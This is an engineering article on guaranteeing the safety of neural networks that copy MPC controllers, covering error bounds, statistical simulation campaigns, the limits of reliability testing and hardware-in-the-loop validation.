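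The theorem does not apply, for example, if the designers know the plant's equations, because they can then restrict themselves to networks that keep the plant stable. For a stable closed loop, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the error summed over the expert's run. L is the network's Lipschitz constant, and C and ρ are constants such that a disturbance of size 1 shrinks to at most Cρᵗ after t steps. The multiplier does not depend on H, the length of the run.

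The theorem also does not apply if the recordings are sufficiently spread out around the expert's path. Even plain behaviour cloning then avoids exponential growth. Adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording can produce this spread if the controls can push the plant in every direction. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) presents theory in which noise of a fixed size is enough, without the repeated expert queries that DAgger requires. Noise may not be enough in practice, since adding it to the examples did not help Mohan Kumar's networks for the bicycle robot.

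Copies that are not simple can also avoid exponential error growth, as did networks in the simulations that output several actions at once and carried them out without using new measurements. Simchowitz and colleagues attribute this to the plant's own stability during each sequence of actions, so the approach would be risky for a plant like x′ = 1.2x + u + w, which drifts away without correction.

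They prove a harsher result for plants that may be unstable without control, where the error can double at every step, whatever form the copy takes. The proof needs a plant with many states, about 43 for a run of 100 steps. Both theorems describe the worst problem in a specially built family, so they do not predict how a typical robot or reactor will behave. They do show that small errors on recorded runs do not, in general, guarantee small errors in operation.

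### Treating the error as a disturbance

Engineers who copy an MPC controller have two advantages over the algorithms in these theorems. They have a model of the plant, since MPC needs one, and they can run the reference at any feasible state. Robust control makes use of both. Alsmeier and colleagues start from the plant's general equation, x′ = f(x, u), and write the network's action as the reference's action plus an error e. If the error is never larger than ε, then

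x′ = f(x, κ(x) + e) = f(x, κ(x)) + w, with ‖w‖ ≤ L_u ε

L_u is the Lipschitz constant of the plant with respect to its input, the most the next state can change per unit of change in the action. The equation describes the reference controlling a plant that is subject to a disturbance w at each step. Designers of robust MPC already know how to handle disturbances of limited size. Alsmeier and colleagues therefore choose ε first, design the reference to withstand the resulting w, and then train a network to stay within ε of the reference.

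The reference withstands the pushes because it plans with tighter limits than the real ones. It predicts future states with a model that contains no pushes, so the real plant gradually departs from the plan. A push in the first step grows by up to L_x in each later step, where L_x is the plant's Lipschitz constant with respect to its state. After n steps, the real state can differ from the planned one by at most

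r_n = (1 + L_x + L_x² + … + L_xⁿ⁻¹) L_u ε

The planned state at step n must therefore stay at least r_n away from every limit. The planned actions must also stay ε inside the actuator's range, so that the actuator can still carry out the network's action. Each plan must end in a terminal region where a simpler controller is known to keep the plant safe. Under these and some further technical conditions, the MPC problem still has a solution at every later step, and the real plant never breaks its limits. The plant also approaches the target to within a distance that depends on the size of the pushes, like the 0.1 in the one-state example. The errors in r_n can grow exponentially, but only over the planning horizon, because the controller replans from the measured state at every step.

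The method can waste much of the available room because its formula ignores the corrections that the controller will make along the way. In the one-state plant, L_x is 1.2 and the total push is at most 0.45, so the real state can differ from the plan by up to 0.45 after one step, 0.99 after two and 1.64 after three. If x must stay between −1 and 1, a three-step plan is already impossible, even though the network keeps x within 0.9.

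Alsmeier and colleagues report the same effect for a simulated drone that moves up and down. They allowed an error of 3 newtons in a thrust that ranges from −30 to 30 newtons, and planned 30 steps ahead. By the end of the plan, the tightening had reduced the permitted range of altitudes by about 31% and of speeds by about 37%. They chose 30 steps as a compromise, because a longer plan looks further ahead but narrows these ranges more. Tube-based MPC, which includes a correcting controller in the predictions, could slow or stop the growth of the tightening, but only if the designers can prove that the corrections shrink the difference between the planned and actual states.

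### From training points to every state

This argument holds only if the network's error stays below ε at every permitted state, but engineers can compare the network with the reference controller at only finitely many states. Hertneck and colleagues published an early neural-network version of the approach in 2018 and checked statistically that the error stayed below ε. Alsmeier and colleagues instead bound how much the error can change between training points.

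Take any state x and the nearest training point x*, at a distance of at most δ. Three things can separate the network's output at x from the reference's output there. The reference's output can change between x and x* by at most L_MPC δ, where L_MPC is its Lipschitz constant. The network's output can change by at most L_NN δ. The two outputs may also differ at x* itself, by at most the largest training error, ε_D. The total must not exceed ε, so

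(L_MPC + L_NN) δ + ε_D ≤ ε, which gives δ = (ε − ε_D) / (L_MPC + L_NN)

If every permitted state lies within this coverage radius δ of a training point, the error limit holds everywhere. In the one-state example, the reference's Lipschitz constant is 0.7. If the network's constant is 1, the training error is 0.01 and the error limit is 0.05, then δ is (0.05 − 0.01) / (0.7 + 1), or about 0.024, and 43 evenly spaced points cover the range from −1 to 1.

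Limiting the network's steepness rules out the kind of fault that random tests miss. The faulty network described earlier had an error of 0.8 at ten states out of 100,000, all very close to x = 1. Its output would have to change by about 0.8 over a distance of roughly 0.0002, which requires a slope of around 4,000. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 cannot have a slope steeper than 1.

The theorem also requires the training point to lie in the same region of the control law as x, where the same constraints bind and the reference's action changes smoothly. This condition is harder to check. A kink between the two points would do little harm, because the action is still continuous there. At a jump, as when the best route round an obstacle switches from left to right, the reference's actions at two neighbouring states can be completely different, and no Lipschitz constant limits the difference.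 Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that these regions can have any shape and that dense sampling alone does not guarantee a training point in the right one. The designers have to choose the spacing by judgement, and the guarantee still depends on there being a training point in the same region as x.

### The reactor example

Alsmeier and colleagues tried the whole procedure on a simulated chemical reactor. Its state is the concentrations of four substances, which must each stay between 0.05 and 0.45 moles per litre. Every half minute, the controller sets the concentration of one substance in the feed to a value between 1.00 and 1.50. The MPC reference plans ten steps ahead, and the network has three hidden layers of 32 neurons.

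| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Error limit ε | 0.05 | Design choice, 10% of the input range |
| Training error ε_D | 0.01 | Design choice; the trained network's largest error was 0.0014 |
| Lipschitz constant of the MPC law | 3.1531 | Numerical estimate from 10,000 states |
| Lipschitz constant of the network | 3.5 | Upper bound enforced during training |
| Coverage radius δ | 0.0060 | (0.05 − 0.01) / (3.1531 + 3.5) |
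| Training points | 6,417,883 | Number that covers the estimated safe set |

The network's constant is a firm upper bound on its steepness, calculated from the weights by multiplying together the largest amplification in each layer. After each training step, the program recalculated the constant and, if it exceeded 3.5, scaled down all the weight matrices until it did not. The finished network's constant was 3.4999.

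The researchers then simulated 100 runs of 160 steps under each controller, with the same disturbances for both. Some runs started near the extremes of the safe set, and none started at a training or validation point. Neither controller broke a limit, and all 16,000 states stayed in the estimated safe set. The network's largest error was 0.000862, about one fifty-eighth of the permitted 0.05. The network took 0.59 milliseconds on average, about 35 times faster than the MPC controller's 20.73. Their slowest times, which are more important for a controller with a deadline, were 1.85 and 85.79 milliseconds.

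In these runs, the error stayed far below the limit at 16,000 new states, which supports the calculation but tests only part of it. The runs cannot reveal a mistake in the reactor model, because the researchers used the same model to design the reference controller and to simulate the plant.

### How firm the numbers are

The theorem is proven, but two of the quantities in the reactor calculation are estimates. One is the Lipschitz constant of the MPC law. The researchers measured the slope of the law at 10,000 states and took the largest value, 3.1531. This is a lower bound on the true maximum, and the theorem needs an upper bound. The result has some slack, because the trained network's error at the training points was 0.0014 instead of the permitted 0.01. With that smaller error, the limit of 0.05 still holds if the true constant is as high as about 4.59, which is 45% above the estimate.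 If the law is steeper than that anywhere in the safe set, the calculation no longer proves the limit. For linear MPC, engineers can calculate the constant instead of estimating it.

The safe set is also an estimate. The researchers laid a grid of 194,481 points over the permitted concentrations and kept the 60,626 at which the MPC problem had a solution that met their requirements. The grid points are 0.02 apart, more than three times the coverage radius, and the researchers did not prove that all the states between them are safe. They also estimated the reactor's own Lipschitz constants numerically, whereas they could calculate the drone's from its equations.

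The number of training points limits the method more severely. It grows as (R/δ)ⁿ, where R is the width of the region and n is the number of states. Halving δ for the reactor would require 16 times as many points, or about 103 million. The present number corresponds to about 50 points along each dimension, so adding a fifth concentration with a similar range would multiply it by roughly 50. At the MPC controller's average computation time in the test, computing the 6.4 million examples takes about 37 hours on one processor thread, and 50 times as many would take about 77 days. Covering the region this way is infeasible for the UR5 network, which has 48 inputs. DAgger needs far fewer examples because it samples only states the system reaches under the network's control, but for the same reason it does not give a bound over the whole region. Alsmeier and colleagues list sampling along trajectories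 as future work.

Making the network less steep and more accurate at the training points also reduces the number of points needed, since both changes increase δ. Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues tried this in an earlier paper, *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2024), which contains the same formula for δ. They assumed that the MPC law has one Lipschitz constant over the whole region, but noted that this need not hold for nonlinear MPC. The 2026 paper needs this assumption to hold only within each region of the law, which admits more controllers but adds the condition about neighbouring training points.

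The earlier paper changes the training procedure so that the network learns both the reference's action and the slope of the control law at each training point, and it penalises large weights. Engineers can calculate the slope from the solved MPC problem. The researchers compared this method with ordinary training on a simulated pendulum that has to swing up and balance, using 350 training points and two small networks. The new method reduced the network's Lipschitz constant from 384.01 to 207.66 and its largest training error from 3.231 to 1.823. During the swing-up, the largest difference from the MPC controller's action fell from 2.975 to 0.649.

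Both networks balanced the pendulum, but the one with ordinary training broke the state limits 46.5% of the time and the improved one 39.6% of the time. Agreement improved more than fourfold by one measure, but violations fell by only about a seventh. The theorem did not apply to either network. Even with an error limit as loose as 5, and without counting the steepness of the MPC law, a Lipschitz constant of 207.66 would require at least 34,000 training points to cover the pendulum's permitted states. The researchers also left for future work the use of a robust reference to guarantee the limits. The experiment therefore shows that the training method helps, but it does not test the guarantee.

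### One margin for several errors

The error margin must also cover disturbances that don't come from the network. Alsmeier and colleagues use ε_ν to bound all of these, including errors in the plant model, outside influences and measurement noise. The reference controller must then withstand a total disturbance of up to L_u ε + ε_ν, where L_u ε is the network's contribution.

In the reactor, L_u is 0.05, so the network's permitted error of 0.05 contributes 0.0025. The other disturbances contribute 0.001, for a total of 0.0035. The resulting tightening removes about a quarter of the permitted range of each concentration by the last step it affects.

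Suppose the engineers learn that the model is less accurate than they thought and that ε_ν should be 0.002. They can design the reference for a larger total, which tightens its limits further and may leave some starting states without a solution. Or they can keep the total at 0.0035 and reduce the network's share to 0.0015, which corresponds to an error limit of 0.03. With the same planned training error of 0.01, the coverage radius halves, and they need the 103 million training points. The network they have already trained might well be accurate enough, since its largest error in the closed-loop runs was less than 3% of even this lower limit. The proof still requires a limit they can guarantee, which those runs don't provide.

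The theorem for the reactor also assumes that the other disturbances are random and independent from one step to the next. Model errors rarely are. If the real reaction is slower than the modelled one, for example, the error pushes the concentrations in much the same way at every step. The tightened limits still cover such an error as long as it stays within ε_ν, because they allow for the worst error within that bound at every step. The proof uses the randomness to show that the plant almost never lands exactly on a boundary where the MPC law is irregular.

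In the one-state plant, the outside disturbance of up to 0.4 and the network's proven error of 0.05 add up to 0.45, which is within the margin of 0.5. If the disturbance could reach 0.46, only 0.04 of the margin would remain for the network, less than its proven error, even though neither the network nor its agreement with the reference had changed.

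## What a simulation campaign can prove

Proving that a network's error stays within a limit at every permitted state soon takes too many training points as the number of inputs grows. Engineers can instead use random simulations to support a weaker claim, that the error stays within the limit in all but a small share of runs. The number of runs they need depends on how small that share must be and how confident they want to be. It does not depend on the number of inputs, so a network with 48 inputs needs no more runs than one with two.

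### How a campaign works

For each run, the engineers do the following:

1. Draw a starting state at random from a stated distribution, along with anything else that varies between runs, such as disturbances.
2. Simulate the plant with the network in control.
3. At every step, compute the reference's action for the same state and record how far the network's action is from it.
4. Score the run as a pass if it meets a criterion they fixed beforehand, and otherwise as a failure.

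A statistical formula then turns the share of passes into a lower bound on the probability that a new run would pass.

The formula applies only to independent results. Each state in a run depends on the one before, so the 100 reactor runs of 160 steps that Alsmeier and colleagues simulated count as 100 results, not 16,000. They also simulated their drone from 100 random starting states, again without a failure. On their own, 100 runs without a failure show with 99% confidence only that fewer than about 4.5% of runs would fail, since 0.955¹⁰⁰ is about 0.01.

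### The 34,980 runs

Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, applied this kind of check to a network that copies a robust MPC controller. Their plant is a simulated chemical reactor with two states, temperature and concentration. The controller sets the coolant flow on a scale from 0 to 2, and they designed the reference to tolerate flow errors of up to 0.0051.

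Each run started at a state drawn uniformly from those where the MPC problem has a solution, and ended when the plant reached the terminal region. A run passed if the network's output stayed within 0.0051 of the reference controller's at every step. This is stricter than checking whether the reactor stayed within its limits. A run that passes is safe indefinitely, because the reference controller's theorem guarantees safety until the plant reaches the terminal region, and a simpler controller keeps it safe from there. A run that fails may also have been safe, so the share of passing runs is a lower bound on the share of safe ones.

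The confidence bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent results is likely to be from its true value. After n runs, with a confidence of at least 1 − δ, the observed share of passes is within ε of the true share, where

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

Hertneck and colleagues chose δ = 0.01 and required a true share of at least 99%. Of 34,980 runs, 99.87% passed, which means about 45 failed:

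ε = √(5.298 / 69,960) = 0.0087

0.9987 − 0.0087 = 0.9900

So, with 99% confidence, at least 99% of the network's runs would pass. The confidence level means that if the network's true pass rate were below 99%, at most one campaign in 100 would give such a good result.

The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a four-core PC. Schwan and colleagues seem to cite this figure for a statistical check, but it also includes generating 1.6 million training examples and training the network. In a separate timing test, the reference controller took 0.71 seconds per state on average, so generating the examples one at a time would take about 315 hours. Hertneck and colleagues note that running the calculations in parallel would shorten this considerably.

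Only the starting state changed between runs. The simulation had no outside disturbances, and the constants of the reactor model stayed fixed, including the cooling constant of 0.117, which sets how strongly the coolant acts. The result therefore covers new starting states of the same reactor, but not a reactor whose cooling had weakened. To cover that, the engineers would have to draw the cooling constant at random too.

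The 1% of runs that may fail are also spread unevenly across the reactor's use. Without disturbances, a starting state that fails once fails every time. If such states lie close together and operators often start the reactor near them, far more than 1% of real runs could fail. Drawing starting states uniformly from the feasible states is convenient, but it probably doesn't match how operators start a reactor.

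### How many runs are enough

Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic when nearly every run passes, because it has to hold for any pass rate, including 50%. Even if every run had passed, it would have required about 26,500 runs for the same claim. A direct calculation needs far fewer. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.01 gives the number of failure-free runs needed for 99% confidence:

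n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 4.6 / p

| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free runs needed | Computing time at one second per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 8 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 77 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.6 million | 53 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 4.6 billion | 146 years |

If one run fails, the engineers need about 6.6 / p runs in total, provided they planned for that possibility. If they retrain the network because of the failure, they have to start the count over, since the earlier runs tested a different function.

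*Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps Hertneck's procedure but replaces Hoeffding's inequality with the empirical Bernstein inequality, which gives a smaller ε when the results vary little. Applied to Hertneck's 34,980 runs, it would give a lower bound of about 99.8% instead of 99.0%. At the same pass rate, around 2,000 runs would have been enough to establish the 99% bound.

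Yu and colleagues also address a weakness in how the original campaign decided when to stop. Hertneck and colleagues add runs until the bound clears the threshold, and 34,980 is almost exactly the number of runs at which a pass rate of 99.87% first does so. Each extra check of the results is another chance to pass by luck, so the true confidence is somewhat below the stated 99%. This matters little here because the Bernstein bound leaves a wide margin, but it could matter for a network that only just meets its requirement. Yu and colleagues therefore require a network that passes to pass again on a fresh set of starting states.

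They also count a run as a failure if the optimisation has no solution along the way or the plant doesn't reach the terminal region in time. Leaving out such runs would make the network look better than it is, since they are likely to be the hard ones. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) similarly gives incomplete runs the worst possible score when comparing a learned controller's running cost with that of the reference. Its starting states are independent of both the training and the choice between versions of the network. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) makes this independence a formal condition of its guarantee, so the scenarios that will validate the controller may not be used to design or adjust it.

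Some recent campaigns aim much higher than 99%. *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (2026) reports 150,000 closed-loop runs of a learned controller, to show a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 with 99.9999% confidence. This required at least 145,087 runs, the number given by the formula for failure-free runs when the permitted doubt of one in a million is split equally between the two properties tested, that the plant keeps its constraints and that it settles near its target. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) points out that a bound on each property is not a bound on both at once. If each property can fail in 1 run in 10,000, up to 2 runs in 10,000 could fail one or the other.

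*Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (Benazet, Ricca and colleagues, 2025) applies Hertneck's method to a network for a battery-powered wrench that tightens bolts with rapid hammer blows. A run passed if the network's outputs stayed within 2% of the reference's, measured against the full output range. Of 35,000 runs, 97.99% passed, which gives a lower bound of 97.1% on the true pass rate with 99% confidence, just above the required 97%. A pass means less here than it does for Hertneck's reactor, because the reference treats its limits on the hammer's movement as soft and may exceed them with a penalty, so close agreement with it doesn't prove that the limits hold.

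### Why testing alone stops short of one in a billion

A bound of 97% or even 99.99% falls far short of what some industries require. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss the figure most often quoted for civil aircraft, fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation, and consider it reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

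Showing by testing alone, with 99% confidence, that a system fails less than once per billion hours would take 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or about 525,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) made this argument about a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and a test that could reliably tell this system from one ten times worse would last about 342 years.

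Testing faster than real time helps only if each test is short compared with the operation it represents. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a month could be tested in 16 days, but a flight control system handles ten or more inputs every second. They added that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it, which is true of a network that copies an MPC controller. The wrench network must produce a new action every millisecond, while the reference controller took 115.9 milliseconds on average to compute the action for comparison on a desktop processor. On a single processor, the comparison therefore runs more than 100 times slower than the tool.

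Developers can fix each failure they find and extrapolate from the improvement, but the returns diminish, as Littlewood and Strigini show with test data from a command and control system. Reaching an average of 289 time units between failures took 22 times that long in testing, and reaching 1,054 units took 70 times that long. Developers tend to remove the faults that show up most often first, so the remaining faults are harder to find and removing them improves reliability less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which is a serious concern for a neural network because retraining may change its output everywhere.

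They also derive a rule for someone who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of running another t hours without one is t₀ / (t₀ + t). A thousand failure-free hours give even odds of another thousand, and a one in ten chance of another nine thousand.

The two papers are often cited together, but their conclusions differ slightly. Butler and Finelli hold that statistical methods cannot quantify the reliability of life-critical software. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit, although others had credited them with one. They argue that what testing can show depends on the system and the budget, and that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software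 Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one useful case, though probably not in every case. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing can bound the rate of unsafe failures but finds that in practice the bound is not low enough for avionics.

### Searching for failures

Random runs use nearly all the computing time on cases where nothing goes wrong. Falsification instead uses an optimiser to adjust the starting state and the disturbances so that the simulated plant comes as close as possible to breaking a limit. One confirmed failure disproves a claim that the controller is always safe, and the developers can add it to the training data.

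When an optimiser searches for failures and finds none, the result is harder to interpret than the same result from a random campaign. The optimiser chooses each run based on earlier ones, so the runs are not independent and the formulas for random campaigns do not apply. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) observes that such searches usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures.

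Importance sampling estimates the probability of failure by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they would normally occur and then correcting for the difference. Suppose a controller fails only in a gust that occurs in one run in a million. Engineers can make the gust occur in one run in ten and count each failure as 1/100,000 of a failure. If 1,000 of 10,000 runs fail, the estimated probability is (1,000 × 1/100,000) / 10,000, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need millions of runs to produce even a few of these failures.

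The method depends on knowing roughly where the failures are. Suppose the controller also fails because of a rare sensor fault, which occurs in one run in 100,000 but in only one run in a million under the changed distribution. A campaign of 10,000 runs will miss this fault 99 times out of 100, and the estimated failure rate will be one in a million when the true rate is 11 times higher. In the remaining one campaign in 100, a single failure from the fault counts as ten, and the estimate jumps to about one in 1,000.

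Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, address this instability. Many methods choose their new distribution from a family that gives almost no weight to remote conditions. Gao and Karniadakis combine such a distribution with a second one that gives these conditions more weight, so that some runs always explore them. In their tests, the estimates were more accurate and converged faster. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* proposes an estimator with a guarantee for a finite number of runs.

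To calculate the correction, engineers also need to know how likely each condition is in normal operation. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) notes that tests of realistic autonomous systems rarely have an explicit model of these probabilities. It instead uses a learned scenario generator, steered by a quick estimate of how close each run would come to failure. The resulting probabilities are only as accurate as the generator's model of normal operation, so engineers face much the same difficulty as in choosing a representative test distribution.

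### Adding other evidence

Claiming more than the tests show requires other evidence. In Littlewood and Strigini's Bayesian calculation, this evidence takes the form of a prior belief about the failure rate, which the test results update. The prior has to be strong. To arrive at a median time to failure of a million hours after only 1,000 hours of testing, an engineer essentially has to believe that figure before testing begins.

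A good record with similar products does not justify such a belief. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of falling short.

Mathematical proof can contribute more, and a neural network has an advantage here over most software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that ordinary programs are discontinuous, so a correct answer for one input is no evidence about the next. If engineers know a network's Lipschitz constant, a test at one state also bounds the network's output at nearby states. Alsmeier and colleagues use this in their coverage argument, which doesn't cover faults in the computer or in the program that runs the network.

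A proof can also be wrong, or rest on an assumption that doesn't hold. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that engineers should treat such doubt formally, since they can rarely be certain of any claim about reliability. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that a controller's failure probability is below one in a billion, but can say nothing about the remaining 1%. In the worst case, the controller is certain to fail if they are wrong, so the lowest failure probability they can claim overall is about 1%. In practice, expensive analyses that declare accidents sufficiently improbable often turn out to be wrong, according to *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025).

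### Whether the simulator is right

The same arithmetic applies to the simulator. If there is a 1% chance that it leaves out something that would make the controller fail, a billion more runs will not reduce that 1%. Littlewood and Strigini made this point in 2011. Once computers can run enough tests, the main doubts are about the test equipment and the means of judging the answers. In this kind of campaign, the simulator is the test equipment and the reference is the means of judging the answers.

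Engineers usually check a simulator in two stages. They first test whether the program solves its equations correctly, for instance by comparing its results with known solutions and checking whether a shorter time step changes the results. They then test whether the equations describe the physical plant by recording the plant's control actions and measurements, feeding the same actions into the simulator, and comparing its predictions with the measurements. These recordings should be different from those used to fit the model. Engineers can then include the prediction error among the disturbances that the error margin has to cover.

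Comparing the simulator with recordings only validates it for conditions like those recorded. Most recordings come from normal operation, because it is dangerous to run a real reactor close to failure just to collect data. Failure searches and importance sampling push the simulator towards those extremes, where its errors may produce false failures or hide real ones.

An error is especially hard to find if the simulator and the reference share it. The obvious way to build the simulator is to reuse the MPC controller's model of the plant, as Hertneck and colleagues did. In the one-state plant, suppose the engineers believe that the deviation grows by a factor of 1.2 per step without control, but the true factor is 1.4. They use the wrong factor both to design the reference, u = −0.7x, and to simulate the plant. In every run the deviation halves at each step, apart from disturbances, and under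 the reference it never settles above 0.8. On the real plant the loop factor is 1.4 − 0.7 = 0.7, and a steady disturbance of 0.4 pushes the deviation towards 0.4 / 0.3, or about 1.33, well outside the range in which anyone has tested the network. The comparison would still show an error of at most 0.05.

Something similar happened with the impact wrench. Benazet and colleagues fitted their model's constants, including the spring's stiffness, to recordings of the tool running. They then used Gaussian process regression, a method for learning a smooth function from data, to correct the remaining errors in the predicted acceleration. The reference controller planned with this corrected model, and the 35,000 runs used it as the plant. In simulation, both the reference and the network kept the angle of the spring at impact close to its target of 0.2 radians. On the physical tool, the angle under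 the network settled at about 0.16 radians. The researchers think a slight mismatch between the model and the hardware is the likely cause. More simulated runs could not have revealed this mismatch, because each would have used the same model for the reference's planning and for the plant.

One remedy is to simulate many possible plants instead of one. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* draws its validation scenarios from a probability model fitted to measured data, so the runs reflect what the data leave uncertain. Its guarantee still depends on the real plant being one the model could produce. If the model has no friction term, for example, none of the simulated plants will have friction.

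Another option is to have a separate team build a second simulator and score the runs on whether the plant stays within its limits. This can expose an error in the reference's model, but two teams may make the same mistake. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 separately written versions of one program. Over a million test inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to some inputs being difficult for everyone. A plant's behaviour near its limits is likely to be difficult for anyone to model. Measurements from the plant itself avoid these shared modelling mistakes, but they are scarce in this field. Gonzalez Arango and colleagues found that researchers had demonstrated most methods of copying MPC controllers only in simulation.

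## What hardware-in-the-loop and physical tests add

In most of the simulations described so far, the network ran on a desktop computer and received the plant's state without delay. In an aircraft or an insulin pump, it runs as compiled code on a small processor that reads imperfect sensors and must finish each step by a deadline. Engineers usually make this move in stages, so that when the behaviour changes they know roughly where to look for the cause.

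### The stages

| Stage | What has become real | What stays simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop (MIL) | Nothing yet; the network runs inside the design software | Computer, sensors, actuators, plant |
| Software-in-the-loop (SIL) | The code that will run on board, compiled for a desktop | Target processor, sensors, actuators, plant |
| Processor-in-the-loop (PIL) | The target processor, or one like it | Sensors, actuators, plant, and usually real-time operation |
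| Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) | The whole control computer, with its connections, in real time | Plant, and usually sensors and actuators |
| Physical test | The plant | Nothing, but engineers restrict the conditions |

Usage varies, and some teams apply the name HIL to set-ups that others would call PIL.

In a back-to-back test, engineers give two stages the same inputs and compare the outputs step by step. Both stages contain the same network, so the outputs should match apart from rounding. The test does not involve the reference controller, but any difference it finds must be added to the bound on the approximation error. If the desktop network stays within 0.05 of the reference, and the code on the target processor stays within 0.002 of the desktop network, then the processor code stays within 0.052 of the reference in the same states.

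*Processor-In-the-Loop Validation of AI-aided Algorithms for On-Board Autonomous Operations* (Silvestrini and Lavagna, 2021) reports such a comparison for satellites that fly in formation. The networks learn the forces that the orbital model leaves out rather than imitating a reference controller, but the test would be the same for networks that imitate one. The control software ran on a 200 MHz microcontroller, comparable to the weakest computers on small satellites. A desktop computer simulated the orbits and exchanged data with it over a USB cable.

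The researchers allowed a difference of 10⁻⁶ m/s² between the accelerations computed by the microcontroller and the desktop, a cautious estimate of the smallest change that current thrusters can make. The measured difference was about 10⁻¹² m/s². The four routines together took about 2.3 of the 100 milliseconds available at each step. A second algorithm, which solves an optimisation problem, needed double-precision arithmetic (about 16 significant digits instead of 7). The microcontroller doesn't support this, so they moved the algorithm to a different board.

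### Faults that appear on the hardware

Rounding is often coarser than in that example. *FPGA Hardware Neural Control of CartPole and F1TENTH Race Car* (Paluch, Bolli and colleagues, 2024) describes networks that imitate nonlinear MPC controllers and run on a Zynq-7020, a chip that includes an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. One of the networks controls a cart-pole, a motorised cart that has to swing a hinged pole upright and balance it. The network's inputs are 12-bit fixed-point numbers, to save space on the chip. Two of the bits hold the sign and the whole-number part, so the inputs can range from −2 to just under 2, in steps of 1/1,024.

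The rounding error is at most about 0.0005, which would rarely matter. A value outside the range is more dangerous. Depending on how the engineers configure the arithmetic, the chip may treat an input of 2.1 as the largest permitted value or wrap it round to −1.9, which could make the network push in the wrong direction. Paluch and colleagues trained their networks at the reduced precision so the weights could adapt to it. A back-to-back test can check the result if it includes inputs near the ends of the range.

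Limited sensor resolution causes another kind of error. The cart's position sensor produces 118.8 counts per centimetre, so one count is about 0.084 millimetres. The controller calculates the cart's speed from the change in position. A change of one count between measurements corresponds to 0.42 centimetres per second at 50 measurements a second, and to 8.4 centimetres per second at 1,000. At the higher rate, a nearly stationary cart can appear to jerk back and forth. Paluch and colleagues averaged the speeds to suppress this noise, which added a delay of 5 milliseconds.

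A controller that is fast enough when tested alone can still miss its deadline when it shares the computer with other programs. Paluch and colleagues also worked with a one-tenth-scale model race car. Its computer could run the MPC controller at most 10 times a second, and at that rate had no capacity left for the program that estimates the car's position. Ducard and Carughi (2024), in *Neural Network Design and Training for Longitudinal Flight Control*, left spare time in each 20-millisecond interval for slow calculations and late messages. Their tilt-rotor drone runs the network on one computer and sends its commands to another.

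Messages can also disappear. If the computer then reuses the last measurement, the network computes the right action for a state the plant has already left. On a HIL rig, engineers can deliberately delay or drop messages to see how much the loop tolerates, without risking an aircraft.

### How a delay changes the closed loop

The one-state plant, x′ = 1.2x + u + w, shows what late data can do. Suppose that the network copies the reference u = −0.7x perfectly. The plant starts on target, and a steady disturbance of 0.4 then begins. If the network receives each measurement one step late, the loop becomes

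xₖ₊₁ = 1.2xₖ − 0.7xₖ₋₁ + 0.4

where xₖ is the deviation at step k. If the measurements are two steps late, the correction depends on xₖ₋₂ instead. The deviations are then:

| Step | No delay | One step late | Two steps late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 1.18 | 1.46 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 2.02 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 1.81 |

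Without a delay, the deviation approaches 0.8 and never exceeds it. With measurements one step late, it overshoots to 1.20, outside the range from −1 to 1 in which engineers have tested the network, before settling at 0.8. With measurements two steps late, the plant oscillates, and the swings grow by about 6% per step. A tank that fails at a deviation of 1.5 would fail at the fourth step.

The weights are the same in all three columns. A back-to-back test on recorded inputs would find no difference either, because the network still computes the correct action for each input. To find the fault, engineers have to run the loop in real time with the hardware's delays, or measure those delays and add them to the simulation.

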